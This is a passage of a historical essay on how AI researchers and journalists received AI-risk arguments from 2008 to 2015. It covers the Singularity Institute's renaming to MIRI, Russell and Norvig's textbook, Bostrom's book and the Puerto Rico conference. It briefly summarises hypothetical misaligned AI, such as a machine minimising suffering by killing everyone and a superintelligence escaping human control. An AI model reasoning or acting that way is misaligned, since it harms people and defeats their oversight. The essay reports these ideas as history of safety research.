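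The panel seems to have gone no further. When Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* three years later in the academic collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, they still described the report as interim and the final version as yet to come. The editors printed two replies with it, one by Itamar Arel, who worked on machine learning, and one by Vinge. Arel read the report as a sign of the frustration of a field that had waited too long for a breakthrough. He thought one could still come fairly soon, perhaps from methods inspired by the brain, and gave "deep machine learning" as an example of a niche that grew out of recent neuroscience. He wrote that simply dismissing the scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". Vinge was more relaxed, although he had contemplated human extinction in 1993. He wrote that talk about the singularity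 was only partly about avoiding disaster, and that more and more people would join the effort, "mostly for happy reasons".

### The engineers' magazine

In June 2008, eight months before the Asilomar meeting, *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of an international society of engineers, published a special report on the singularity. In the introductory editorial, *Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette made fun of people who hoped to upload their minds and never again face death, illness or bad food. He called Kurzweil the leading spokesman for this "life-everlasting version" of the singularity.

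Zorpette mainly questioned the believers' motives. He found their timetable suspiciously convenient, because the great advances always came just soon enough to save them. He also accused them of wild extrapolation and a poor grasp of neuroscience, but left the details to his contributors. He acknowledged that some versions of the singularity "dispense with the life-everlasting stuff" but said little more about them. He mentioned the danger from machines once, as something science-fiction writers had imagined, and the AAAI panel would also attribute it to science fiction. Zorpette rejected Kurzweil's dates and mind uploading, but he considered conscious machines a matter of time and did not discuss whether they would be safe.

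Rodney Brooks was the only leading AI researcher among the invited contributors. In *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot*, Brooks (2008) argued that powerful AI would not spring from a sudden technological "big bang" and was already evolving in symbiosis with people. He accepted that powerful AI would come but rejected a fast intelligence explosion, as he had at the 2007 Summit. If he was right, the risk is lower but still exists.

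The other contributors mostly had different targets. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) criticized the idea of exponential technological growth "work[ed] through to its logical conclusion", which is essentially Kurzweil's claim. The neuroscientists Koch and Tononi (2008) expected people to create artificial consciousness eventually, though perhaps not in the way the most popular scenarios described. A machine can be dangerous without being conscious, so their article has little bearing on AI risk.

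Lists of famous doubters from this period need careful reading for the same reason. An archived copy of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* names the neuroscience entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins, the computer scientists John Holland and Jaron Lanier, and Gordon Moore as people who dispute "the plausibility of a technological singularity". Moore is on the list even though Kurzweil's argument starts from Moore's Law. But someone could dispute the plausibility of a singularity because they expect the curves to flatten, the feedback loop to stop or mind uploading never to happen, without thinking that advanced AI would be safe.

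### A journalist's mistake

John Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky for the video site Bloggingheads.tv in 2008. He also wrote about the mystery of consciousness for the *Spectrum* issue and debated Kurzweil at that year's Summit. Years later, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan admitted that the interview had gone badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. If a science writer who knew the subject this well could make that mistake, other journalists must have made it too. But this is evidence about journalists, and researchers had other ways of finding out what Yudkowsky thought.

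By his second interview with Yudkowsky, Horgan no longer confused Yudkowsky's views with Kurzweil's. Yudkowsky told him that Moore's Law could not predict when AI would arrive and that it was false to tell people they were on course for "great and wonderful times". Horgan still called Yudkowsky's beliefs preposterous, and asked why he was wrong to regard the singularity as an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to predict facts about the world by "psychoanalyzing people". He argued that some people will be escapist whether or not an AI can improve itself, so their escapism is poor evidence about AI. The same answer would also apply to Zorpette's editorial. Clearing up the confusion with Kurzweil had made Horgan more curious about Yudkowsky but had not persuaded him, so at least in his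 case the label could only have been part of the problem.

### Aaronson's reply to Kurzweil

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who had worked on AI as a student, gave his reasons at much greater length in *The Singularity Is Far* (Aaronson, 2008). He was responding to Kurzweil's book, which he had read the week before and liked more than he had expected. Kurzweil struck him as a humane idealist, and they agreed that people should overcome disease and death with technology if they can.

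Aaronson rejected Kurzweil's timetable. Kurzweil saw steady progress with occasional hiccups, while Aaronson saw "a few fragile and improbable victories" that war, greed or environmental collapse could undo. He had learned from his own field that a person can state a problem with perfect clarity and still have no idea how to solve it, so he preferred to work on easier questions that somebody would have to answer first. He had learned from Selman at Cornell and programmed football-playing robots there, though the robots taught him little about intelligence. In his experience, AI was making exciting progress but had an enormous distance left to go. If forced to guess, he said, he would call human-level AI "a slog of many more centuries or millennia", with possible surprises along the way.

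He also doubted Vinge's horizon, the idea that future machines would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. In the theory of computation, all machines above a modest threshold can simulate one another, differing only in speed. By analogy, he thought people could still understand a world run by superhuman minds if they played it back in extreme slow motion. He may be right about understanding, but the replay would help little with control because people could watch it only after the event. A mind that runs ten thousand times faster than ours, to use his figure, gets through a year of thought in about 53 minutes.

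Aaronson's post hardly mentions the possibility that an AI with the wrong goals could destroy humanity. He took the danger of extinction seriously, but he was thinking of human stupidity on a planetary scale. For two years he had been reading *Overcoming Bias*, the blog where Yudkowsky then published most of his essays. Yet when he explained why he did not spend his life worrying about the singularity, he responded to Kurzweil's book. The association with Kurzweil seems to have harmed AI safety here, because he had set the terms of the debate even for a reader who knew of Yudkowsky's alternative.

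Yudkowsky made this point in the comments. He recommended his own paper on AI as a global risk and suggested that it would shed light on what Kurzweil chose not to talk about. He also argued that Aaronson was mistaking ignorance of how to build AI for knowledge that it was far off. When heavier-than-air flight was five years away, he wrote, it still looked fifty years away or impossible. That is a fair criticism of Aaronson's guess about millennia, though Aaronson had made the guess only under protest.

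When a commenter accused Kurzweil of bad mathematics and "raging nutjobbery", Aaronson replied that he was willing to accept the term "singularity" and that Kurzweil's error, extreme technological optimism, was "one of substance". Another commenter, Michael Nielsen, said he had been unable to finish Kurzweil's book but had enjoyed Vinge's original paper on the singularity, which he found clearer and much shorter.

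### In the standard textbook

The most favourable treatment of AI risk in these years appeared in the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The edition came out in 2009 but is dated 2010. Russell and Norvig mention the singularity on page 12, and on page 27 they say that guaranteeing that what researchers create is really Friendly AI is "a concern", citing Yudkowsky and Omohundro. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a LessWrong post, reproduces the relevant passages.

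Near the end of the book they discuss six risks of developing AI. Five of them, including unemployment and the loss of accountability, get a paragraph or two each. The sixth, that success in AI might mean the end of the human race, gets three and a half pages. Russell and Norvig explain three ways in which an AI system could be more dangerous than ordinary software:

- It could misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that is not happening and launches a counterattack.
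- Its designers could give it the wrong utility function, the formula by which it scores outcomes. A machine told to minimise human suffering might reason that people will always find ways to suffer and that killing everyone would bring the total to zero.
- It could learn its way into behaviour that nobody intended. They considered this the most serious of the three and the only one unique to AI.

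Russell and Norvig quote Good on the intelligence explosion under the last of these, then turn to Vinge, Moravec, Kurzweil and transhumanism. Students therefore read about AI risk in the same few pages as Kurzweil, but Russell and Norvig presented it as a technical problem with named causes. They also included Good's condition about keeping the machine under control. One reader of the LessWrong post had never noticed this condition before and found that the Singularity Institute's web page for the Summit had left it out.

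After discussing Asimov's laws, they turn to Yudkowsky's proposals for Friendly AI and add that a fixed set of goals would not be enough, because moral opinions change. If people in 1800 had built a very powerful AI and given it the morals of their day, it would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But a machine free to revise its goals might reason that it may kill humans for the same reason that humans kill annoying insects. They conclude that even a program meant only to play chess or prove theorems needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself.

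The institute, by then renamed MIRI, published a selection of the passages in *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013). It noted that 1,200 universities used the book and welcomed "such mainstream academic exposure". As an interested party, it naturally chose the most favorable ones, and readers can easily skip a passage in the second-to-last chapter of a long textbook. Still, the book trained much of the profession, and its citations of Yudkowsky are hard to reconcile with the idea that the singularity label made his work too disreputable to cite.

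Russell's interest in the question also predated the institute. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) recalled that the 1995 first edition of his textbook with Norvig ended with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which raised the possibility of good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusion. He and Norvig had come to the question through their field's stated goal, and they did not drop it when it later became associated with Kurzweil.

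### The argument without the curves

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers, who had spoken at the Summit the year before, published a long analysis of the singularity in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He used "singularity" to mean Good's intelligence explosion, and he set out the argument as a series of premises that a critic could attack one at a time. The journal printed replies in 2012, several by AI researchers.

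AI researchers disagreed sharply about the singularity argument. Drew McDermott of Yale University thought that writing it out only showed how little substance it had. Jürgen Schmidhuber, on the other side, complained that work on self-improving programs was already well ahead of what philosophers and futurists knew about. Marcus Hutter distinguished an explosion of speed, in which the same minds merely run faster, from an explosion of intelligence, and asked whether intelligence has an upper limit. The possibility of a limit is one of the few objections AI researchers raised in these years that could count against AI risk itself.

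## The sale of the Summit and the change of name, 2012 to 2013

In the summer of 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who had run the Singularity Institute since the previous November, asked LessWrong readers to suggest a new name for it. A link-back on an earlier post, *Help! Name suggestions needed for Rationality-Inst!*, dates his request to 19 June. *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"* (2012) opens with a story about a potential supporter who found the institute's old website and wondered whether its mission was worth caring about. The supporter sent the site's short summary of the case to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves, having noticed the word "singularity" and, in Muehlhauser's account, "apparently" not read the summary.

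If it happened that way, it is a very clear case of the label effect, because the institute's argument did not use the curves. Muehlhauser described his researchers as mostly agnostic about Moore's Law. The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) backs this up, since it told supporters that nobody could confidently call human-level AI either near or far off, and that they should plan accordingly.

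The story is weak evidence, though. Muehlhauser told it second-hand, gave no names or dates, and quoted nothing from the critique. He also ran the institute and was using the story to argue for a new name. The story depends mostly on a claim he qualified with "apparently". One commenter suggested that the researcher might have read or skimmed the summary and still thought of Kurzweil, because its first paragraph said that AI past some threshold "would snowball, creating a cascade of self-improvements". That does sound like accelerating change to an outsider. In that case the researcher misread the argument as well as the label, and might have replied the same way if the institute had had a different name.

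The commenter proposed easier remedies. The institute could put a line about safe AI under its name and rewrite the summary to begin with the dangers of a smarter-than-human machine, introducing the intelligence explosion later. Such a machine would need good goals whether or not an explosion followed.

### "Oh, Kurzweil!"

Only one commenter in the thread reported seeing a similar case, in which "a prestigious academic type" dismissed the institute out of hand because of its name. The commenter did not give the academic's field. Muehlhauser mentioned a friend in Britain who never used the word "singularity" when he talked about AI risk, because the people he knew thought Kurzweil's version "a bit mental". Another commenter summed up the usual reaction to the institute's name as "Oh, Kurzweil!" and thought Kurzweil had a virtual trademark on the word.

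These dismissals came from one AI researcher, one academic who may or may not have worked on AI, and some acquaintances, all as remembered by people who sympathised with the institute. That is very little evidence, but such dismissals would rarely be recorded. The institute heard about the researcher only because the supporter got in touch anyway, and a commenter pointed out that other people may have asked a similar friend, received a similar answer and never written.

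Explaining the difference did not help much either. A commenter said that someone who already connects the word with technology curves, on hearing that there are several kinds of singularity, can dismiss it all as "internal doctrinal squabbling" among people who obsess over curves. Yudkowsky's division into three schools was correct, but it required an audience willing to listen to the explanation.

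Confusion with Singularity University seems to have been more common. When supporters discussed the new name in January 2013, one recalled that almost everyone who did not know both organisations well had mixed them up, including nearly every journalist. But the supporters' examples involved journalists and acquaintances, not AI researchers.

### The case for keeping the name

Several commenters thought the name was an asset because it attracted people, some of them very able, who were interested in accelerating change and therefore already comfortable with strange ideas about the far future. One commenter thought Louie Helm, later the institute's deputy director, had found the institute this way, though Muehlhauser afterwards credited its writings on AI. Another suspected that the word "singularity" set the institute apart from the huge number of academic institutes with "AI" in their names.

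The association with Kurzweil had improved the institute's standing with one reader, who had confused Yudkowsky with Kurzweil and assumed that he had built character recognition software. The reader wrote that Kurzweil's status was "pretty low" but "not zero", and thought less of Yudkowsky after discovering the mistake. Kurzweil had been producing working inventions for decades, and Yudkowsky had nothing comparable to show an engineer. The label could therefore hurt or help the institute's credibility, depending on the technical reader.

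Money was also a consideration. When a commenter suggested that the old institute keep running the Summit and a new organisation take over the work on AI risk, somebody replied that the Summit provided a lot of the revenue.

The most awkward objection was that a better name might only delay the same verdict. One commenter doubted that the academic who dismissed the institute by its name would have thought better of it after a few hours of reading, since many of its premises seemed more far-fetched than a singularity. A much angrier commenter wrote that a crackpot organisation should keep its crackpot name so that outsiders could easily recognise it, and that changing the name to attract donors was dishonest. This commenter considered the most popular suggestion, "Center for AI Safety", especially misleading because the institute did no work on the safety of self-driving cars or any other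 existing AI. Another reader disliked the comment's tone but agreed that switching to a more euphemistic name looked suspicious.

The comment was insulting, but it raised a fair question about researchers who dismiss things by their labels. Researchers don't have time to read every summary they receive, so it is sensible for them to put off one containing a word that usually accompanies bad arguments. But this can lead them to miss a good argument that uses the same word. The institute's supporters and critics disagreed about whether its argument was good, so they also disagreed about whether the researcher in Muehlhauser's story had made a mistake.

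Another commenter thought the name mattered less than the people. The institute warned that building general AI without a proof of its safety was extremely dangerous, yet its website listed Steve Omohundro and Ben Goertzel as advisers, and both were reportedly trying to build it. The commenter acknowledged that they might since have changed their minds.

### What a new name could not fix

On 11 May, less than six weeks before Muehlhauser's request, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell published a long critique on LessWrong, "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute". According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he questioned whether the institute's speculative work could produce usable insights or measurable results, and thought it relied too heavily on theory without empirical support.

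Karnofsky also attacked the plan for Friendly AI itself. He argued that a superhuman machine that maximised a supposedly Friendly formula would be extraordinarily dangerous, because everything would depend on the formula containing no mistakes. He thought the institute had neglected a safer design, which he called tool AI. A route planner shows the driver the best way to the airport, and the driver decides whether to take it. A much more capable program could work the same way. He also thought the institute's scenario depended on many assumptions all being true. Five independent assumptions that are each 80 per cent likely, for example, have only about a one in three chance of all being true.

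These objections have answers. For instance, people who own a very good tool will be tempted to let it act for them, and a long chain of assumptions matters less if several different chains lead to disaster. But none of the objections concerns Kurzweil or the word "singularity". Karnofsky knew the institute well and took the dangers of AI seriously, and he was still unconvinced. Though he was not a machine learning researcher, a machine learning researcher who had read as much as he had would have run into the same difficulties. A new name could get more people to start reading, but it could not change the arguments they found.

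The new name could not improve the institute's record as an organisation either. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, had discovered that a former contractor had embezzled money, $118,803 according to the *Timeline*. Karnofsky had complained in 2011 that outsiders could check very few of the institute's achievements. The institute worked on such problems during 2012. In MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Muehlhauser reported that it had built its first comprehensive donor database, tightened its accounting and produced more peer-reviewed publications in one year than in all previous years combined. He admitted that the count included some papers whose publication had slipped into 2013. Even so, publishing more papers addressed Karnofsky's complaint better than a new name could.

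### The sale

Singularity University approached the institute about buying the Summit in late 2011, more than a year before the sale went through. Muehlhauser did not mention this when he asked for new names in June 2012, and disclosed it only in the January 2013 newsletter. In June he said only that the idea of a change was not originally his, that it deserved some market testing, and that the institute "almost certainly" would not change its name within the next year, though it did so seven months later.

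Meanwhile, the institute was still branding itself with the word "singularity". By July 2011 it controlled singularity.org, which it pointed at a page of questions and answers about the singularity, and in the first half of 2012 it seems to have moved its whole website there. The *Timeline* describes the 2012 move as going the other way, as a retreat from singularity advocacy, but it probably has the direction backwards, because the institute was still running its site from singularity.org in January 2013. In September 2012, Muehlhauser (2012), in *Greetings from the Executive Director*, still thanked supporters for their help "as we work toward a positive Singularity". The institute ran its last Summit that October.

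On 6 December Singularity University (2012) announced that it had acquired the Summit, along with the Singularity Institute brand and the singularity.org address. The institute would continue under a new name, not yet chosen, and would help produce some later Summits. The university planned to expand the conference to cover the subjects it taught, including energy, medicine, nanotechnology, entrepreneurship and design. Kurzweil was the university's co-founder and chancellor. By then, most people who knew the word "singularity" took it to mean accelerating change, which the university taught.

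*The Singularity Wars* praised the two organisations for settling the matter with a payment. It cited the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people who can bargain freely will pass a right to whoever values it most.

Neither side announced the price. The best clue is in the institute's tax returns, which ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* summarises:

| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
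|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | $664,211 | $1,006,055 | $1,329,419 |
| Programme services | $282,134 | $295,086 | $1,203 |
| Sales of assets | $0 | $332,324 | $365,806 |
| Total expenses | $955,744 | $1,314,099 | $702,093 |

The institute reported no income from selling assets in 2010 or 2011, then $698,130 in 2012 and 2013 combined. If this was payment for the Summit in two instalments, the price was roughly $700,000. But ProPublica's summary does not identify the assets, and it also shows a $129,329 loss on asset sales in 2014, so the institute evidently sold other things too. The Summit's price could therefore have been a good deal lower.

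The returns also show that income from programme services, which made up 30 per cent of the total in 2011, almost vanished after the sale, so the Summit had probably supplied most of it. Spending fell by about $612,000, twice as much as that income did, partly because the institute no longer had to put on a conference. Donations rose by 32 per cent in 2013, but there is no reason to credit the new name, because they had risen by 51 per cent the year before under the old one.

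### From movement to research

The institute presented the sale as part of a larger change of direction. Muehlhauser wrote in the December newsletter that for twelve years it had mostly built a movement, through the Summit, LessWrong and other programmes. He said it now had enough supporters to find researchers worth hiring, if it could pay them, and declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". The institute had already moved its training in rational thinking to a new nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality. Most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team", so the institute still needed donations for its running costs. MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) described a "profound transition" and asked for $115,000, which a group of donors would double.

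Muehlhauser said in the university's press release that the institute was looking for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, but he did not mention machine learning researchers. The institute wanted more credibility with technical people, but it set out to hire people who worked on proofs rather than on systems that learn from data. The change of name alone therefore did not bring it closer to machine learning.

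On 30 January 2013 the institute announced that it had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It said it chose the name after "much discussion and market research". Researchers had told it that they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and that an organisation's activities can change over time. It pointed to the Santa Fe Institute, the Stanford AI Laboratory and similar places whose names reveal little about their work. So it passed over "Center for AI Safety" and all other names that described what it did. The commenter who knew the dismissive academic had given similar advice in June. That commenter wanted a name that suggested advanced technical research, and thought words like "safety" and "friendliness" would remind people of Hollywood.

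*The Singularity Wars* noted that the name was vague enough to suit almost any AI laboratory, including one that wanted to build machine intelligence as fast as possible. It also saw an advantage in avoiding the phrase "artificial intelligence", which had been taboo in the software industry since the early 1990s, when the field lost much of its funding and reputation in an AI winter. Its author had worked for a software company where nobody used the phrase even internally, although one founder had a doctorate in computer science and another a master's degree in AI. The new name let the institute "ditch two taboo words at once". The taboo was probably weaker in universities, since the Stanford and MIT laboratories that MIRI cited as models both had AI in their names. But Kurzweil was not the only source of embarrassment, because a group that promised human-level AI would have sounded disreputable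 to some software companies whatever it called itself.

### Two reasons for one change

In June 2012 Muehlhauser worried that the institute's name was keeping away "many of the people we care most about reaching". In January 2013 the institute said it had agreed to change the name to avoid confusion with Singularity University. It did not mention Kurzweil or its own reputation.

The official reason for the change of name was true. Singularity University had bought the brand, so the institute could not have kept the name, and plenty of people did confuse the two. The institute did not add that the word was doing it harm, but little can be read into that omission. It had just sold the word for a large sum, Kurzweil was the buyer's chancellor, and the two organisations still expected to put on conferences together, so it had good reason not to mention the harm. Muehlhauser came closest in the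 press release, where he said that the meaning of "Singularity" had "broadened" since 2000, which sounds like a polite version of his complaint in June.

When the institute asked for suggestions for a new name, it had known for at least six months that Singularity University wanted the Summit. That rules out the simplest explanation, that the institute grew ashamed of its name, decided to drop it and then found a buyer. Muehlhauser may have written his post partly to find out how supporters would react if a deal required a new name, or he may have thought of the two matters as quite separate. His assurance that nothing would happen for a year suggests that he did not yet expect the deal to settle the question, unless he was keeping the negotiations quiet.

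Both reasons probably mattered. The sale forced the change and set its date, and the institute's doubts about the word "singularity" made the name easy to give up. An organisation that prized its name would have asked a high price for it or sold only the conference. Nobody knows whether the institute would have renamed itself without an offer.

The market research could have helped here, since it is the only known time in these years that the institute asked researchers about names. But MIRI published only what the researchers wanted from a new name, not how many it had asked, what fields they came from, or what they thought of "singularity". A few dozen answers about that word would have been better evidence of the label effect than all the anecdotes in the thread.

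### New words for the same work

Muehlhauser's online introduction to the subject, *Facing the Singularity*, also changed its name. The Computer History Museum's *Luke Muehlhauser*, a short biography from his time as the Singularity Institute's director, lists it under that title, and the January newsletter still used the title when thanking a volunteer for work on the French translation. The *Timeline* records its publication as a book, *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, on 1 February 2013, two days after the institute changed its own name. The new title was more exact because it named Good's feedback loop, which the institute had meant by "singularity" for years, and it could not lead a reader to expect Kurzweil's graphs.

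Commenters in June had warned against putting "Friendly AI" in the new name, because people who did not know the jargon might imagine "making androids to be friends with people", or some kind of therapy. Others liked the term because a layman who took "friendly" at face value would get a rough but usable idea of the institute's work.

In November 2012 Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász spent a week in Berkeley working on what the December newsletter called "Friendly AI Math". A few months later Muehlhauser, in *Greetings From The Executive Director*, referred to it as "(what we now call) the 1st MIRI Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection". The problem was that a machine that reasons about its own reasoning needs some way to represent which of its statements are true, and in classical logic this leads to paradoxes such as "this sentence is false". The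 four found that they could avoid many of these paradoxes by giving statements probabilities instead of calling them simply true or false. A logician could be interested in that result without holding any view about superhuman machines, and the new name made this easier to see.

Michael Anissimov, the media director, left in January, after the sale of the Summit and what Muehlhauser called major changes to the institute's public communications strategy. But MIRI kept using the term "Friendly AI". The fund from the sale was still for Friendly AI researchers, and the selection from Russell and Norvig's textbook that MIRI published in 2013 had "Friendly AI" in its title. The mission statement from that year, which the *Timeline* quotes, used neither "Friendly" nor "singularity". It began with research and raising awareness, and its last clause allowed MIRI, "as necessary", to "implement a smarter-than-human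 intelligence with humane, stable goals". In 2000 the founders had described this goal as creating a Friendly, self-improving AI.

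## After the renaming, 2014 to 2017

If the word "singularity" was the main thing putting machine learning researchers off, they should have become more receptive after January 2013, when the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Two leaders of the field discussed the singularity in interviews in 2014, and neither took it very seriously. But in both cases the interviewer brought up the singularity and didn't ask whether advanced AI could be dangerous.

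### Two interviews

Yann LeCun, who had recently become director of Facebook's AI laboratory, gave the first in February 2014. In *Part 2 of the Interview with Yann LeCun* (Piatetsky, 2014), on the data science website KDnuggets, the interviewer asked him how far AI would go and whether we would "reach Singularity as described by Ray Kurzweil".

LeCun called intelligent machines "a matter of time" and expected them to rival humans, but he gave no date. He compared research to driving in thick fog, where researchers with a new technique feel that they are on an open highway when they are in a parking lot with a brick wall at the far end. He named five earlier waves of AI that had brought "irrational hype" and then a backlash, though each had left useful tools behind. He thought the sixth might be deep learning, his own specialty, which trains neural networks with many layers.

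LeCun then said progress that feels exponential might still be a sigmoid, or S-curve, because the two look alike at first. He added that a singularity requires more than exponential growth, because growth has to become infinite, and that futurists seem to leave out the friction that slows real processes down. He is right about the mathematics, but Kurzweil's own curve stays finite, and Kurzweil built it from a chain of S-curves. LeCun's history of AI is also a chain of S-curves, in which a new method eventually replaces each one that stalls. Their real disagreement was over whether the next method arrives on schedule or after a long stall.

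LeCun's last point was that futurists have an incentive to make bold predictions, particularly when they want them to come true. That is a good reason to discount Kurzweil's confidence. It applies less to people who predict a catastrophe, since they presumably don't want one, although they may want attention or donations. LeCun accepted that machines would one day match people, which is the premise that arguments about AI risk most depend on. His objections to Kurzweil did not address whether people could control such machines.

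Michael I. Jordan, a statistician and machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, was even less interested. Lee Gomes interviewed him for *IEEE Spectrum* on 3 October 2014, in *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data* (Gomes, 2014). Gomes asked whether Jordan would think more or less of someone in Silicon Valley who professed to be a big believer in the singularity. Jordan said that he luckily never met such people, because he lived in "an intellectual shell of engineers and mathematicians". When Gomes pressed him, Jordan said that, setting aside his academic role, he would be entertained, as he was by science fiction. Gomes pressed him again, and Jordan described the subject as part philosophy and part literature, and said that as far as he could tell it produced no "algorithmic ideas".

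Jordan judged the subject by whether it gave him anything to use in his work. He said he never met the believers, so his answer is not an example of the label effect, though it resembles one. He applied the same test to respectable subjects. A minute later he called quantum computing real and interesting but said it had no impact on his research.

He did worry about unreliable systems. Earlier in the interview he compared people who draw conclusions from large datasets without estimating their errors to engineers who use no science to build thousands of bridges, many of which will fall down. He said society could not tolerate that forever and the field would eventually "have to give real guarantees". He meant statistical mistakes, not machines beyond human control. Still, someone who asked him how to guarantee that a powerful system behaves as intended would probably have had a longer conversation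 than someone who asked about the singularity.

Jordan was unhappy with the published interview and responded on 22 October with a post called "Big Data, Hype, the Media and Other Provocative Words to Put in a Title", reprinted in Pharmaceutical Intelligence's *Michael I. Jordan* (2014). In *Thoughts on big data from Michael Jordan* (Domagoj, 2014), a message to a university mailing list, one reader relayed his protest that he did not consider big data a delusion and thought it was changing society. The blogger daemonmaker (2014) summarised the complaint as being about the title and introduction, which made much stronger claims than Jordan's answers. Neither reader mentioned an objection to the passage on the singularity, so there is no reason to discard it. But the magazine also wrote the heading over that passage, "How Not to Talk About the Singularity", which is harsher than anything Jordan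 said in it.

In the same blog post, Daemonmaker wrote more directly of meeting "so many AI/ML people" who thought that the singularity folks were "just crackpots". The blogger enjoyed philosophy, was undecided about the singularity and thought it deserved proper argument, but admitted that its community seemed to have more than its share of crackpots. This is better evidence than the anecdotes the Singularity Institute's supporters shared in 2012, because the blogger was not trying to rename an organisation. But it is only one person's impression, and "singularity folks" could mean anyone from Kurzweil's readers to MIRI's staff.

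### Bostrom drops the word

By then the people who worried about AI were trying hard to get rid of the word "singularity." Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) had begun a chapter on the intelligence explosion by explaining what they were not claiming, because people associated the word with several ideas that they would not defend. On his website, Yudkowsky told readers to "forget the word" because it had acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations" since the institute's early days. He also wrote that his kind of singularity had little to do with Moore's Law.

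Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, made the most influential attempt to replace the term. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could escape their control and that the problem needed serious work in advance. Bostrom avoided "singularity" because people had used it in many different senses and because it had picked up an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of this was irrelevant to his argument, so he preferred "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence". He presented the change as a gain in clarity, but his second reason suggests that he was also thinking about reputation.

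Bostrom also argued that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously did not need "curve-fitting exercises", though he opened with the history of economic growth. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double in size: 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. The move to farming therefore made growth about 246 times faster, and the move to industry made it another 144 times faster. A third jump as large as the second would have the economy doubling every 16 days, which Bostrom gave as about two weeks. He had already said, in the chapter's first paragraph, that he placed little weight on this pattern.

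This clearly explained why AI risk does not depend on Kurzweil. But the same pages include a graph of world output that runs flat for thousands of years and then shoots straight up, which is what a reader who associated the subject with Kurzweil would expect. Anyone who only skimmed the first chapter could have concluded that the risk did depend on his ideas.

On other points Bostrom was closer to LeCun than to Kurzweil. He noted that forecasters had put human-level machines about twenty years away since the 1940s, and he suspected that this distance suited them because it was near enough to attract attention, far enough to leave room for imagined breakthroughs, and perhaps about as long as the rest of their careers. He also quoted Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine, including the condition about control that Kurzweil's epigraph had left out.

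Other writers still connected Bostrom with the singularity despite his choice of words. The New Yorker's profile *The Philosopher of Doomsday* traced his book to ideas he had met two decades earlier as a transhumanist, in a movement that expected accelerating technology to culminate in "the Singularity". Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) later presented him as Kurzweil's successor, who had made the ideas Kurzweil popularized respectable. These writers had some reason to make the connection, because Bostrom had been a transhumanist, and a new vocabulary could make his argument more precise but couldn't change that history.

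Other readers objected to what Bostrom had written. *Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), a review on a machine learning blog, criticized him for never defining intelligence, a fault it found in many contributions to the debate. The objection matters whether the idea is called a singularity or a superintelligence, because an intelligence explosion assumes that intelligence is something a machine can keep gaining.

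### Puerto Rico and the letter

The physicist Max Tegmark and several others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. From 2 to 5 January 2015, it brought AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers together in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) gives the programme. The organisers excluded journalists and barred participants from sharing one another's statements without permission. This let researchers discuss AI risk without appearing in newspaper stories illustrated with killer robots.

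Most of the sessions covered economics, law and the prospects for human-level AI. One, on the Sunday afternoon, was called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", and its questions included whether "friendly AI" was possible. Bostrom, Bart Selman, Jaan Tallinn and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave talks, and then Vinge and Yudkowsky joined a panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind and the roboticist Murray Shanahan. So the vocabulary and some of the people of the Singularity Summits were still there. Kurzweil was not on the programme or in the group photograph, but Neil Jacobstein, a former president of Singularity University, represented it. According to the participants' biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015), Jacobstein had also chaired one of AAAI's conferences, so the futurists and the profession overlapped more than the stereotype suggests.

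Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, was the organisers' most useful ally. He helped plan the meeting, spoke on its first morning about the long-term future of intelligence, and headed the list of prominent signatories to the open letter that followed. Machine learning researchers could not easily dismiss him as an outsider, as they could Bostrom or Yudkowsky. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) set out the research the letter called for. They wanted AI to be "robust in the sense that the benefits are guaranteed", which is very close to what Jordan had asked of data analysis.

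The letter came out on 11 January. According to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, its first signatories included over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. The total eventually passed 11,000. The signatories named in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) include LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the three best-known figures in deep learning, none of whom appears in the Puerto Rico programme or photograph. Jacobstein, Ben Goertzel and Yudkowsky are also named. AAAI reprinted the letter in its magazine under the same title in 2015, and the magazine's editor noted that many of the society's fellows had signed.

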